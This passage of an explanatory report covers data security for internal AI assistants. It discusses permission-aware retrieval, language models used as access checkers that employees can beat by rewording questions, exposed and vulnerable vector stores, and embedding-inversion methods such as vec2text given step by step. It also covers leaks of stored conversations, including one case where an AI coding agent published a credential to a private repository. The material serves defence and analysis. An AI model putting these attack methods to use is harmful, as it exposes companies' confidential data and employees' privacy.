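Microsoft also supports a simpler method in which the application passes the user's identity as ordinary text and the search compares it with text stored on each document. This works with any version of the service, but it relies on the application to supply the correct identity.

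Permission-aware retrieval protects only the search. It would not have fixed the missing record check that exposed search histories in Lilli, and it does not stop hidden instructions in documents the employee is allowed to read.

### Filtering before the search or after it

A system can apply the filter before or after ranking the chunks. Suppose the ten chunks closest to a question include nine that the employee is not allowed to read. Filtering after ranking removes those nine and leaves one. Filtering first ranks only permitted chunks, so it still returns ten if that many exist. The nine replacements will match the question less closely than the ones they replace, and some may be irrelevant, because top-k retrieval has no minimum score.

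The usual remedy for filtering afterwards is to fetch more candidates. If an employee may read a fraction s of the corpus, and permitted chunks are spread evenly through the ranking, then a list of n candidates contains about n × s permitted ones. To end up with k results, the search needs roughly

n = k / s

candidates. For ten results, an employee who may read a tenth of the corpus needs about 100 candidates, and one who may read 3.6% needs about 278.

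*HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship to predict recall, the share of the best permitted chunks that the search finds. When the candidate list is short, predicted recall is n × s / k. With 100 candidates, the employee who may read 3.6% of the corpus would get a recall of 0.36, so the assistant would miss nearly two thirds of the passages it should use. According to the paper, vector databases typically limit the candidate list to 1,000. At that limit, someone who may read less than 1% of the corpus would get fewer than ten results on average, unless the software keeps extending the search.

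Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the even spread is a simplification. Employees mostly ask about their own work and can usually read the files on it, so everyday recall should be better than the formula predicts. It should be worse when someone asks about a department whose files they can't read.

The simplest way to filter first is to compare the question with every permitted chunk, which is exact but slow when there are millions. An index makes the search faster. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to similar ones, and the search follows these links towards the vectors closest to the question. If the search cannot pass through forbidden vectors, it may fail to reach permitted ones. Specialised indexes such as ACORN arrange the links so that the search still works under a filter.

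For security, where the filter runs matters more than whether it runs before or after the ranking. A database can filter after the search and still release only permitted rows. If the application does the filtering, the forbidden chunks have already left the database and may have reached the application's logs or an outside company's reranker. Microsoft's account lists this among the pitfalls to avoid.

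Row-level security moves the filter into the database. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, and the database applies it to every query, even if the developer forgot to include a filter. In the PostgreSQL database, the table's owner and the most powerful administrator accounts normally bypass these rules, so the rules don't restrict an assistant that connects through one of those accounts.

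A live check at the source deals with stale permission lists. After the search selects candidate documents, the assistant checks in SharePoint or the claims system whether the employee can currently open each one. This adds a request per document to every answer, and the assistant must withhold the text if the source does not respond. It makes sense to filter on the stored lists first and run live checks only on the few chunks that remain, perhaps just those from sensitive collections.

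### Separate indexes for groups and tenants

A company can also give each group its own index. A search in the claims index cannot return a legal document that isn't there, and it spends no time on forbidden chunks. The drawback is that a document five groups may read has to be stored in five indexes. This duplication takes little extra storage for tenants, the separate customer organisations that share one software service, because they normally have few documents in common. It takes more for groups inside one company, which share many documents.

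Zhong and colleagues measured this trade-off with a million Wikipedia passages, 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. A role is a job function, such as claims officer, to which the company assigns permissions. They compared one shared index under PostgreSQL's row-level security, a separate index for each role, a separate index for each distinct combination of roles, and their own compromise, HoneyBee.

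HoneyBee starts with one index and repeatedly splits the largest, moving whole roles into a new index and copying any documents that both sides need. At each step it chooses the move with the largest estimated gain in speed relative to the extra storage required, stopping at a storage limit set in advance. It keeps each role's documents together because searching two small indexes usually takes longer than searching one that combines them, since search time grows only with the logarithm of an index's size. An index that serves several roles still needs a permission filter.

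They simulated four permission structures and compared speeds at a recall of 0.95:

| Permission structure | Share of corpus an average user may read | Storage with one index per role | Storage with one index per combination of roles | HoneyBee against row-level security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5 times | 3.5 times | 6 times faster with 1.4 times the storage |
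| Random permissions | 5.4% | 3.8 times | 74.9 times | 1.3 times faster with 1.9 times the storage |
| Two-level roles, up to 3 per user | 12.8% | 7.0 times | 134 times | More than twice as fast with about 3 times the storage |
| Two-level roles, up to 9 per user | 28.5% | 7.0 times | 408 times | Little to gain, as even one index per role is hardly faster |

The sixfold gain comes from the simplest structure, in which each person has one role and departments share little. Real companies accumulate exceptions, so their results may be closer to those in the other rows. When users are allowed to read more than a quarter of the corpus, a shared index with a filter is almost as fast as the alternatives and takes up much less storage. Combined with ACORN, HoneyBee ran about three times as fast as a single ACORN index and used 1.2 times as much storage.

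These experiments measured speed, recall and storage. Zhong and colleagues did not test which design is more likely to leak documents through a mistake. The likely mistake with separate indexes is sending a user to the wrong index, and with a shared index it is leaving out the filter.

### Can a language model enforce the rules instead?

Access lists are tedious to maintain, so some researchers have tried describing the rules in words and having a language model apply them. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built such a system for retrieval-augmented generation. A model first uses descriptions of the roles to identify which ones might reasonably ask the user's question, and refuses if the user's role is not among them. Otherwise, the system adds the role to the search query, writes an answer, checks it against the retrieved text, and has the model judge whether the user may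 see the answer.

The test of ARBITER used the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which each class of character may use only certain spells. The corpus contained 603 spell descriptions, and a character's class stood in for an employee's role. Of 389 questions, the system should have blocked 261 and allowed 128. With the best of four small models, ARBITER decided correctly 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a conventional filter that matched the user's class with labels on the documents. ARBITER's F1 score was 89%, and the filter's was 93%.

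F1 combines precision, the share of blocked questions that deserved blocking, with recall, the share of forbidden questions that the system blocked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ARBITER's recall was 0.91, so about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions got through. Its precision was 0.87, which implies that it also refused about 35 of the 128 legitimate questions, more than a quarter. The conventional filter, with a recall of 0.98, let about five forbidden questions through.

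The comparison probably overstates ARBITER's advantage. Lorenzo and colleagues attribute some of the conventional filter's errors to the model answering from its own knowledge of the game after the filter had withheld the document. A model is unlikely to have learned an insurer's confidential files in training, so that kind of leak should be rarer in a company. Lorenzo and colleagues did not measure the delay from running several model checks on each question, and they say the gap may be unacceptable where even a few leaks matter.

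Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) ran a more formal test in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. They took Spider and BIRD, two collections of questions about databases, and added rules giving four roles access to different tables and columns. The models had to translate permitted questions into SQL and refuse forbidden ones. A fixed program determined the correct decision in each case.

Having one model write the query and a second check it against the rules worked better than having a single model do both. On Spider, the two-model setup raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score from 0.80 to 0.88. A small Mistral model further trained on examples of the rules scored 0.93 on Spider but only 0.66 on BIRD, whose databases and rules it had not been trained on. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" but then supplied the forbidden query.

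When a model checked requests, the reported rate of wrongly granted ones rose from 5.5% for short policies, averaging 2,700 characters, to 33% for long ones, averaging 22,700. The 33% is hard to reconcile with the recall of 0.974 reported alongside it. If that recall refers to refusals, as the paper indicates, the checker would have missed fewer than 3% of forbidden requests. The figures are consistent if precision and recall actually describe granted requests. Either way, the checker made mistakes applying SQL GRANT statements, which PostgreSQL itself enforces exactly if each query runs under the user's own account.

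Error rates like these are too high for a sole control because an employee can reword a refused question and try again, which would not work against an access list. If a forbidden question has a 9% chance of getting through and each rewording is an independent attempt, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%. Real attempts are not fully independent, but an employee who learns from each refusal may do better than this. Both studies used small models from 2024 and 2025. Current models would probably make fewer errors, but even with a 1% error rate, the probability that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%.

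Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, therefore places permission checks outside the model, so that nothing the model writes can give a user access to more data. In a small synthetic test with 21 questions, an agent without any permission check broke the rules seven times, and one with checks and validation outside the model never did. This supports external checks, but the test did not compare them with ARBITER's approach, in which the model enforces the rules. A model can still serve as a second check on text that has already passed the access list.

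### The Copilot confidential-email fault

Some companies want to keep certain text away from the assistant even when the person asking is allowed to read it. In Microsoft 365, they can put a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", on an email and write a data loss prevention rule telling Copilot not to use labelled items. Microsoft (2025) announced in June that these rules would cover emails sent on or after 1 January 2025.

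On 21 January 2026 customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails despite their labels. Microsoft's notice on the fault, CW1226324, dates from 3 February. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation, a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The problem did not appear to affect other folders.

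The first alert described the fault only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", and the alert went largely unnoticed for two weeks, according to The Stack. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, and the fix had reached most of the affected systems by 20 February. TechInformed found no figure in the incident notices for the number of customers or emails affected.

The emails were in users' own folders. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's position that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see, which would mean that no employee read a colleague's mail. The fault still put text into prompts and answers that the company had excluded it from, and that text could then end up in stored conversations.

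The Office365ITPros article describes a test of the rule after the fix, using a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The article notes that sent confidential mail ends up in Sent Items, so this case should have been easy to test before release. A company can run the same check by placing labelled test messages in each kind of folder and asking the assistant about them after every update.

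### What permitted documents reveal together

The reply in that test was harmless because the person asking had written the email. The same reply to somebody else would have confirmed that a confidential email about the project existed. An assistant can disclose a confidential fact without quoting any forbidden text, and it can also disclose one by combining documents that the employee is allowed to read.

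Suppose everyone in the insurer's claims department can open three files. The June budget lists eight staff and $41,600 in monthly salaries. The July budget lists seven staff and $36,400. A newsletter names an adjuster who left at the end of June. If nobody else's pay changed, the adjuster earned $5,200 a month. None of the files gives that figure, and permission-aware retrieval would correctly return all three.

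Statisticians call this a differencing attack, and a patient employee could always have done it by hand. With an assistant that can run several searches and do the subtraction, the employee needs to ask only one question. The employee may carry out the attack unintentionally, because a model asked what the adjuster earned may work out the answer without being told to subtract.

Klisura and colleagues argue that permissions for generative systems must also limit what a model can infer, but document permissions cannot express such a limit. Reviewing combinations of documents in advance is also impractical, because a corpus of 10,000 documents contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three.

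Companies can reduce the risk by restricting totals for small groups, much as statistical agencies suppress figures that cover only a few people. They can also keep payroll files out of the general corpus and have a model check whether answers reveal a named person's pay. That check would catch the direct question about the adjuster, but not an employee who asks for the two totals on different days and subtracts one from the other.

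## What does an attacker get from an exposed vector store?

Permission-aware retrieval controls what the assistant shows each employee. An attacker who connects directly to the vector store bypasses those controls and can usually read company documents in plain text, because most stores keep the text of each chunk next to its vector. The attacker can then search by meaning to find passages about passwords or pay.

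### Stores open to the internet

Developers designed many vector databases for local experiments, where a login would get in the way. Chroma, a popular open-source store, has authentication off by default. If a developer installs it on a cloud server with a public address and doesn't change that setting, anyone on the internet can read the contents and usually change them.

In April 2025, the security company UpGuard found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet (UpGuard, 2025). It requested a list of each database's collections (separate groups of documents) and then their contents. Of the 1,170 databases, 406 (35%) returned data without a login. The rest required authentication or were empty. Some of the empty databases may also have lacked a login, so at least 406 had none.

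Most of the 406 looked like experiments with little data of their own, but one had 4,315 collections. Several held details of hotels and flats in India that their owners probably meant to show website visitors. Others held more sensitive data. One contained customer support chats that an e-commerce service had apparently loaded to improve its chatbot, and another exposed personal data about members of a creator programme run by Canva, a design platform.

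Other counts used different definitions. Trend Micro found more than 200 Chroma servers without authentication in mid-2025, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* reports that TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business, identified 2,500 exposed Chroma servers between September and December 2025. That figure appears to include every server the researchers could reach, whether or not it required a login, so it is most comparable to UpGuard's 1,170. If the same share returned data as in UpGuard's count, about 870 of the 2,500 would have done so. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, TrendAI's own report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, says a significant number of exposed AI servers run outdated software and lack proper security controls.

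Two further surveys describe what open stores contained but do not count the stores. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) covers six other products, including Qdrant, Weaviate and Milvus. LeakIX's scanner, which connects to databases and queries them, found a Qdrant store with over a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found medical records, national ID numbers and facial recognition data linked to employee profiles. It also found a store of support tickets containing customers' passwords, which its researchers used to log in to those customers' accounts on other platforms.

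These surveys show that real company data ends up in open stores, but not how often. A scanner collects an address, a product name and whatever the database returns. That may not reveal who owns the database, or whether a patient list is genuine or made up for a demonstration. Scanners also can't reach a store inside a company's private network, where an internal assistant's store should be, so the 35% figure can't be applied to internal assistants. UpGuard, Trend Micro, LeakIX and Orca all sell security services, which gives them a reason to publicise their most alarming finds.

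### Flaws in stores that require a login

Switching on authentication would have closed the stores that UpGuard opened, but it did not protect every Chroma server. In May 2026, *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) described a flaw, CVE-2026-45829, that let anonymous attackers take over some of them. Tonglet works for HiddenLayer, an AI security company.

An attacker could run code on the Python version of Chroma's server without logging in. A request to create a collection can name an embedding model, which the server downloads from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can upload one. Some models include their own code, and the request could also tell the server to run it. The server loaded the model before checking the login, so the attacker's code had already run by the time the server rejected the request with what looked like an ordinary failure.

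That code could read everything the server process could, including the stored data and any passwords or API keys in its settings. Checking the login first would have kept anonymous attackers out, but a logged-in user could still have named a malicious model. In September, OSV's vulnerability database entry *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) recorded a related flaw that any user with permission to update a collection can exploit.

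HiddenLayer searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found that 73% of the exposed Chroma instances were running version 1.0.0 or later, the versions with the flaw. That figure overstates how many an attacker could take over, because Chroma also has a Rust server that is not affected, and its official container images have used that server since 1.0.0. Tonglet does not say how many of the 73% were running the affected Python server.

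Tonglet first reported the flaw to Chroma on 17 February and tried three more times before publishing on 18 May. Chroma had released version 1.5.9 on 5 May, but Lammerts's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) found the flaw unchanged in its code. In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) listed every version from 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected, with no solution available. Snyk's release page, *chromadb*, still showed 1.5.9 as the latest around October. Companies therefore had to switch to the Rust server or restrict who could connect to the Python one.

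Tonglet's account of the ChromaDB flaw implies that anyone who can send the server a request can exploit it. On an office network, that could be any employee or an intruder using an employee's laptop. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* says the flaw does not affect servers that are only on internal networks, which is true of attacks from the internet but misleading for a company assistant.

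A login also fails to protect data if the store does not check what each user may open. In June, HiddenLayer (2026) reported that Chroma's older interface finds a collection by its identifier without checking which tenant owns it. A separate HiddenLayer advisory describes the same flaw in the database behind Chroma's cloud service and enterprise deployments. A logged-in customer could therefore open another customer's collection if they learned its identifier. The same kind of missing check exposed Lilli's search histories.

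The application connected to a store can also expose the store's key. AnythingLLM, a program for chatting with one's own documents, can keep them in a Qdrant store protected by a key. NVD's *CVE-2026-24477 Detail*, a US government record published in January 2026, reports that versions before 1.10.0 could disclose this key in plain text to anyone who requested a certain setup page. Anyone with the key could read and write the whole store, even though Qdrant's authentication worked as intended. A read-only key would have prevented changes to the store but not theft of its contents.

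A third way in is SQL injection, which resembles the break-in at McKinsey. Drupal's *amazee.ai Private AI Provider* (2026), a September advisory about an add-on for the Drupal website software, reports such a flaw in the add-on's vector search. The add-on built database commands from search filters without properly cleaning the filter values. Permission-aware retrieval often relies on such filters, so an attacker might be able to use this kind of flaw to bypass them.

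### Reconstructing text from vectors

Some companies keep only vectors with an outside host and store the documents themselves, on the assumption that a list of numbers reveals nothing useful. Embedding inversion undermines that assumption. John Morris and colleagues introduced the best-known method, vec2text, in 2023. It works by repeated guessing:

1. The attacker runs a large collection of public texts through the same embedding model that the company uses, then trains a language model to guess a text from its vector.
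2. This model, the inverter, makes a first guess at the text behind a stolen vector.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen vector.
4. A second trained model, the corrector, receives both vectors, the difference between them and the guess, and writes a better guess.
5. The attacker repeats the comparison and correction until the cosine similarity stops rising.

Suppose the stolen vector is (0.8, 0.6) and belongs to the note "We refused claim 4471 because the geyser was worn out." The first guess, "The insurer rejected a water damage claim", has the vector (1, 0) and scores 0.8. Subtracting the guess's vector from the stolen one gives (−0.2, 0.6). The corrector has learned which changes of wording tend to move a vector in that direction. Its next guess mentions an old geyser, has the vector (0.96, 0.28) and scores 0.936, compared with 1 for the right sentence.

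In this two-number example, many unrelated sentences could also score 1. A real embedding may have 1,536 numbers, and a text that matches nearly all of them is likely to be the original or close to it.

Elaasar and Lopes report in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) that vec2text, at its best, exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts, which are about two dozen English words long. In November 2026 they published their own test of the method on two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and an older open model, GTR-base.

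The researchers trained an inverter and a corrector for each embedding model on about 8.8 million short web passages. Training for the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five professional graphics cards, which a small company or a criminal group could easily afford. An attacker has to train the pair only once per embedding model and can then use it on vectors stolen from any company that uses that model.

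The test texts were 60 to 80 characters long, roughly one short sentence, with 800 in each of five categories. The attack could make up to five corrections per text. Elaasar and Lopes counted a text as recovered if every word was right, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Type of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
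| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Many of the failed reconstructions were close to the original text. Reconstructions of ordinary prose averaged between 87 and 98 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and has a maximum of 100. But a reconstruction can score high and still get important details wrong. If the original were "We refused claim 4471", a reconstruction that read "We refused claim 4472" would score almost as well as an exact copy. Elaasar and Lopes did not separately measure the recovery of names or numbers.

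The 47.4% was measured on chatbot requests containing words such as "symptom" or "patient", not on medical records. Many of these requests probably had stock openings like "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can predict without much help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with a wrong vector or none, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the vectors. They trained each model only once, tested only English texts and tried only one kind of attack, so OpenAI's higher rates do not prove that its embeddings are generally less private.

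Attackers can also recover text more accurately than Elaasar and Lopes did. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran vec2text against GTR embeddings of texts cut to 32 tokens, using attack models trained on texts of that length. On a set of Wikipedia passages, they got a score of 93 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how far two texts share the same words in the same order. Elaasar and Lopes got 42 for GTR on their own Wikipedia passages. The passages and settings differed, but the gap suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how well the attacker's training matches the stolen material.

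Text length probably matters most in recovering text from an internal assistant's vectors. The assistant's chunks are often several hundred words long, and Feng and colleagues note that longer texts are harder to recover. But employees' questions are about as long as the texts in these experiments, and an answer cache has to keep vectors of earlier questions to recognise repeats. An inverter might do better on that small cache than on the main index, and a question such as "Can I be dismissed while on sick leave?" is sensitive in itself.

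### Attacks that need less information

Vec2text requires a large set of texts paired with vectors from the victim's embedding model, and the ability to embed new guesses. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) reviews the field and describes two newer methods that relax these requirements.

In ALGEN (2025), the attacker picks an embedding model other than the victim's and uses public data to train a generator that turns that model's vectors back into text. A linear map, which is a fixed table of multipliers, then converts the stolen vectors into vectors the generator can use. Suppose the victim's model places two texts at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker's model places them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Those two pairs show that the map is a 90-degree rotation. Real models do not correspond this exactly, so the map is approximate, but estimating it takes far fewer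 examples than training a new inverter.

Zero2Text, from 2026, reconstructs text from vectors without a trained inverter or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. The attacker generates candidate sentences with an ordinary language model and sends some of them to the victim's embedding model. The attacker uses the returned vectors to repeatedly refine a linear map between a local embedding model and the victim's, and uses that map to decide which candidates to pursue. The attack still requires access to the victim's embedding model, but anyone can buy access if the model is a commercial service.

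All the attacks that Raelijohn and colleagues compare need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Keeping the model's name secret is weak protection, because the number of values in a stolen vector already narrows the choice. Raelijohn and colleagues also show how to identify the model without any vectors. They send the same question to the target system and to copies built with candidate models, then compare the documents that come back:

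J = (documents both systems return) / (documents either system returns)

If each system returns three documents and they share two, J is 2/4, or 0.5, and the attacker can rule out that candidate. The method assumes the attacker has the same documents as the target, so it works on a public corpus such as Wikipedia, but an outsider could not use it in this form on a private company corpus.

### What the defences protect, and what they cost

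Disguising the vectors achieves little while the readable chunks are stored beside them. The first defence is therefore to require a login and keep the store on a private network, so that only the assistant's own servers can connect. These measures do not reduce retrieval quality. UpGuard says the search engine Elasticsearch also once left authentication off by default and changed this after frequent leaks. Companies can also limit the damage from a break-in by removing passwords and unnecessary personal data before indexing, which would have prevented the account takeovers that Orca describes.

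Encryption at rest protects the data on a stolen drive or backup. It does not help against someone who can query the running database, because the database decrypts the data to search it and returns readable results. Chroma's *Changelog* lists customer-managed encryption keys as a December 2025 addition. A customer can usually cut off the host's access by withdrawing such a key, but this also stops the customer's own searches.

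If the text is stored elsewhere, a company can add a little random noise to each vector. GTR's vectors have 768 numbers and a length of 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each number has a length of about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28. The noisy vector's cosine similarity to the original is then about 1 / √(1 + 0.28²), or 0.96. That is close enough for most searches to return similar results, but the noise makes the text much harder to recover with an inverter.

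Secret scaling multiplies every vector by a number that only the company knows. This leaves cosine similarity unchanged, but Feng and colleagues point out that it is easy to undo. Multiplying (0.8, 0.6) by a secret 5 gives (4, 3), which has length 5. An attacker who divides by that length gets (0.8, 0.6) back without knowing the secret beforehand.

Applying the same secret rotation to every vector also preserves their similarities, and dividing by the length does not reverse it. But a rotation is a linear map, so an attacker who knows the texts behind enough of the stored vectors can calculate it, much as ALGEN aligns two models. For vectors of 1,536 numbers, about 1,536 suitable pairs of text and vector would determine the rotation exactly. Someone who could both add documents to the corpus and read the stored vectors could produce those pairs.

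Feng and colleagues propose replacing the documents' vectors with vectors of invented questions. In their method, Shadow Queries, a language model reads each document and writes questions that the document might answer. Software sorts these into ten groups by meaning and picks one from each. The vector store receives the vectors of those ten questions in shuffled order, and a separate table links each one to its document. When an employee asks something, the search finds the most similar shadow query and follows its link to the document. An attacker who inverts a stored vector recovers an invented question instead of the document's text.

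They compared this with added noise on ten public datasets, using 100 search queries and 100 inversion targets for each. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the reconstruction shares with the original, and NDCG measures how near the top of the results the relevant documents appear. Both run from 0 to 1. Averaged across the ten datasets, the results were:

| Measure | No defence | Added noise | Shadow Queries |
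|---|---|---|---|
| Words recovered (ROUGE-1) | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Retrieval quality (NDCG) | 0.431 | 0.429 | 0.415 |
| Largest loss of NDCG on one dataset | none | 0.013 | 0.075 |

Shadow Queries gave the attacker the least, but it harmed retrieval on some datasets considerably more than the averages suggest. On ArguAna, where each query has one correct document, the search found that document in its top ten results for 66 of 100 queries without a defence and only 55 with Shadow Queries. Feng and colleagues chose the noise level on a single dataset so that noise and Shadow Queries would have similar retrieval quality, but across all ten datasets, noise harmed retrieval less. Slightly stronger noise might therefore have narrowed the gap in privacy.

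When an attacker who knew how Shadow Queries worked tried to piece documents together from several recovered questions, average ROUGE-1 rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Some of that overlap is common words such as "the", but the questions can reveal secrets. "Why did we refuse claim 4471?" reveals the refusal even if the attacker never sees the note. Feng and colleagues tested the defence against inversion only with vec2text on 32-token texts, not with ALGEN or Zero2Text.

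The method requires ten vectors per document instead of one, and a language model has to process the whole corpus. It also works only if the company keeps the documents, and preferably the table of links, out of the attacker's reach. It best suits a company that distrusts the host of its vector store but can protect its own document database. The host then returns only identifiers, and the company's system can check the employee's permissions before fetching any text.

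## What risk do stored conversations carry?

The index holds copies of documents that exist elsewhere, but a conversation log also holds information that nobody has put in a document. If a human resources manager spends a week asking the assistant about notice periods in Leeds, the cost of ending a lease and the rules for consulting a union, anyone who reads those questions can guess that an office is closing, even if nobody has written a memo about it yet.

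Employees also paste material from systems that the company never connected to the assistant. The claims officer might copy a doctor's letter from a medical portal and ask for a summary. The letter is then in the log, even if the company deliberately kept the portal separate from the assistant. Passwords and API keys end up in the log the same way when somebody asks for help with a failing script.

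Unlike most documents, a stored conversation has no access list, only an owner, and the application's own code enforces that ownership. The application often keeps everyone's messages in one table and reads it through one account, which is how a single flaw could expose 46.5 million messages at McKinsey. Stored conversations can also quote documents that the user has since lost permission to read, even if retrieval checks permissions and no longer returns them.

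### Where the copies accumulate

Deleting a chat may remove only the copy in the application's database. Others commonly exist in these places:

| Place | Why it keeps conversations | Who can usually read them |
|---|---|---|
| Application database | To display past chats and give the model earlier turns | The employee; database administrators |
| Debugging and tracing tools | To show developers the full prompt, retrieved chunks and answer behind a fault | Developers; often the outside company that runs the tool |
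| Analytics and test sets | To classify what staff ask about, or try new software on realistic prompts | Product and research teams |
| Model provider | To detect abuse, investigate faults or speed up repeated prompts | Some of the provider's staff |
| Resellers and routers | To pass requests on, bill for them and sometimes log them | Each company on the route |
| Backups | To restore the database after a failure | Backup administrators |
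| Shared links | To let a colleague see a chat | Anyone with the link, if it is public |

Public links to chats can spread further than the sender expects. International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results Containing API Keys* (2026) describes how publicly shared chats containing API keys and CVs appeared in search results in July.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found an open storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, a platform that gives customers access to many AI models. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the bucket contained 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) also mentions business documents. Those chat logs make up less than 1% of the files. The average file was about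 1.3 megabytes, far larger than a typical text conversation, so most of the volume was probably images, documents and other uploads. Cybernews did not confirm that anyone had misused the data. Customers could not have closed the bucket from their own systems, because an intermediary held the conversations.

A breach that affected Notion, which makes workplace software with a built-in assistant, is closer to what an internal assistant faces. Notion sent chat transcripts to Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, to be classified for a feature that shows customers how their staff use AI. Attackers broke into Fireworks twice in October. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that one attack came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's development machines. A Notion customer's conversations could therefore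 depend on the security of Fireworks's cloud host, which is three contracts away from the customer.

Fireworks had promised Notion by contract that it would keep no data. Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* reports that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where. They also lacked the results of tool calls, which would have included anything the assistant had looked up that way. But a missing label gives little protection if the chat itself names the company or the project.

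Fireworks first told Notion on 2 November that the attackers had taken only invented test data. Four days later, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved. Notion contacted affected customers on 9 November and advised them to replace any credentials they had pasted into the assistant.

### Two million marked prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports the broadest test of what outside companies do with prompts. Between July and November, Moore's team at Dragos, an industrial security company, sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and decoy credentials, such as keys to empty Amazon Web Services accounts. Each link and credential appeared in only one prompt, so if somebody used one, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked and by which route they had sent it.

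Researchers found evidence that attackers were stealing data from inside three providers. The earliest theft began in mid-July, and none of the three knew until the researchers told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that in the largest case, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including about two hundred AWS keys. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran. The attacker was therefore probably copying traffic as it arrived, and a rule against storing prompts afterwards would not have helped.

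The attackers tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and attempted to add users of their own. The providers handled real customers' requests alongside the decoys, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied the real requests too. This is an inference, but the attackers would have had little reason to copy only the decoys.

Other leaks required no break-in. On one marketplace, the cheapest seller received each request and could read it by switching on request logging. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. A router that customers had chosen for other reasons was forwarding some of their traffic to this marketplace without notifying them. McDaniel (2026) explains in *Dragos Canary Study* that every company along a route can read the whole prompt and response, but a customer's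 privacy setting binds only the company that receives the request first.

Many services offer a "zero data retention" setting, under which they do not routinely store a prompt after answering it. Some of the requests stolen from the three providers were sent with this setting on. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name also opened links from more than half of the marked prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those flagged for no retention or no data collection. Some of these prompts had been sent to American companies hosting the lab's models, so the traffic had made its way back to the lab.

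An opened link is weaker evidence than a typed password, because it shows that software extracted the link but not that a person read the prompt. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, the Chinese developer MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in a security log and opened some automatically. It acknowledged that these included no-retention requests. MiniMax said it had stopped the practice on the routes it had confirmed and had deleted the links. It also said it found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked.

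One of Dragos's observations is harder to explain as automatic scanning. Twenty-four days after a prompt was sent, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link and concluded that the poster had a stored copy of the full prompt. But a log of links extracted from prompts would also have contained the full address, so the episode proves that somebody kept the link, not that they kept the rest of the prompt.

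OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three providers after the report. It also withdrew no-retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The research did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

Together AI, one of the providers that responded publicly, traced its leak to a copy made for testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had saved samples of requests, mainly from four days in June and July, in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that opened the repository. An outsider downloaded the samples, which included customers' prompts and five of the researchers' decoys.

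These results apply only partly to an internal assistant. A company that buys directly from a large model developer avoids the marketplace sellers. The number of decoys stolen also does not show how likely a particular company's prompts are to leak, because the researchers chose where to send the decoys. However, the method misses anyone who reads a company's plans but never uses the key.

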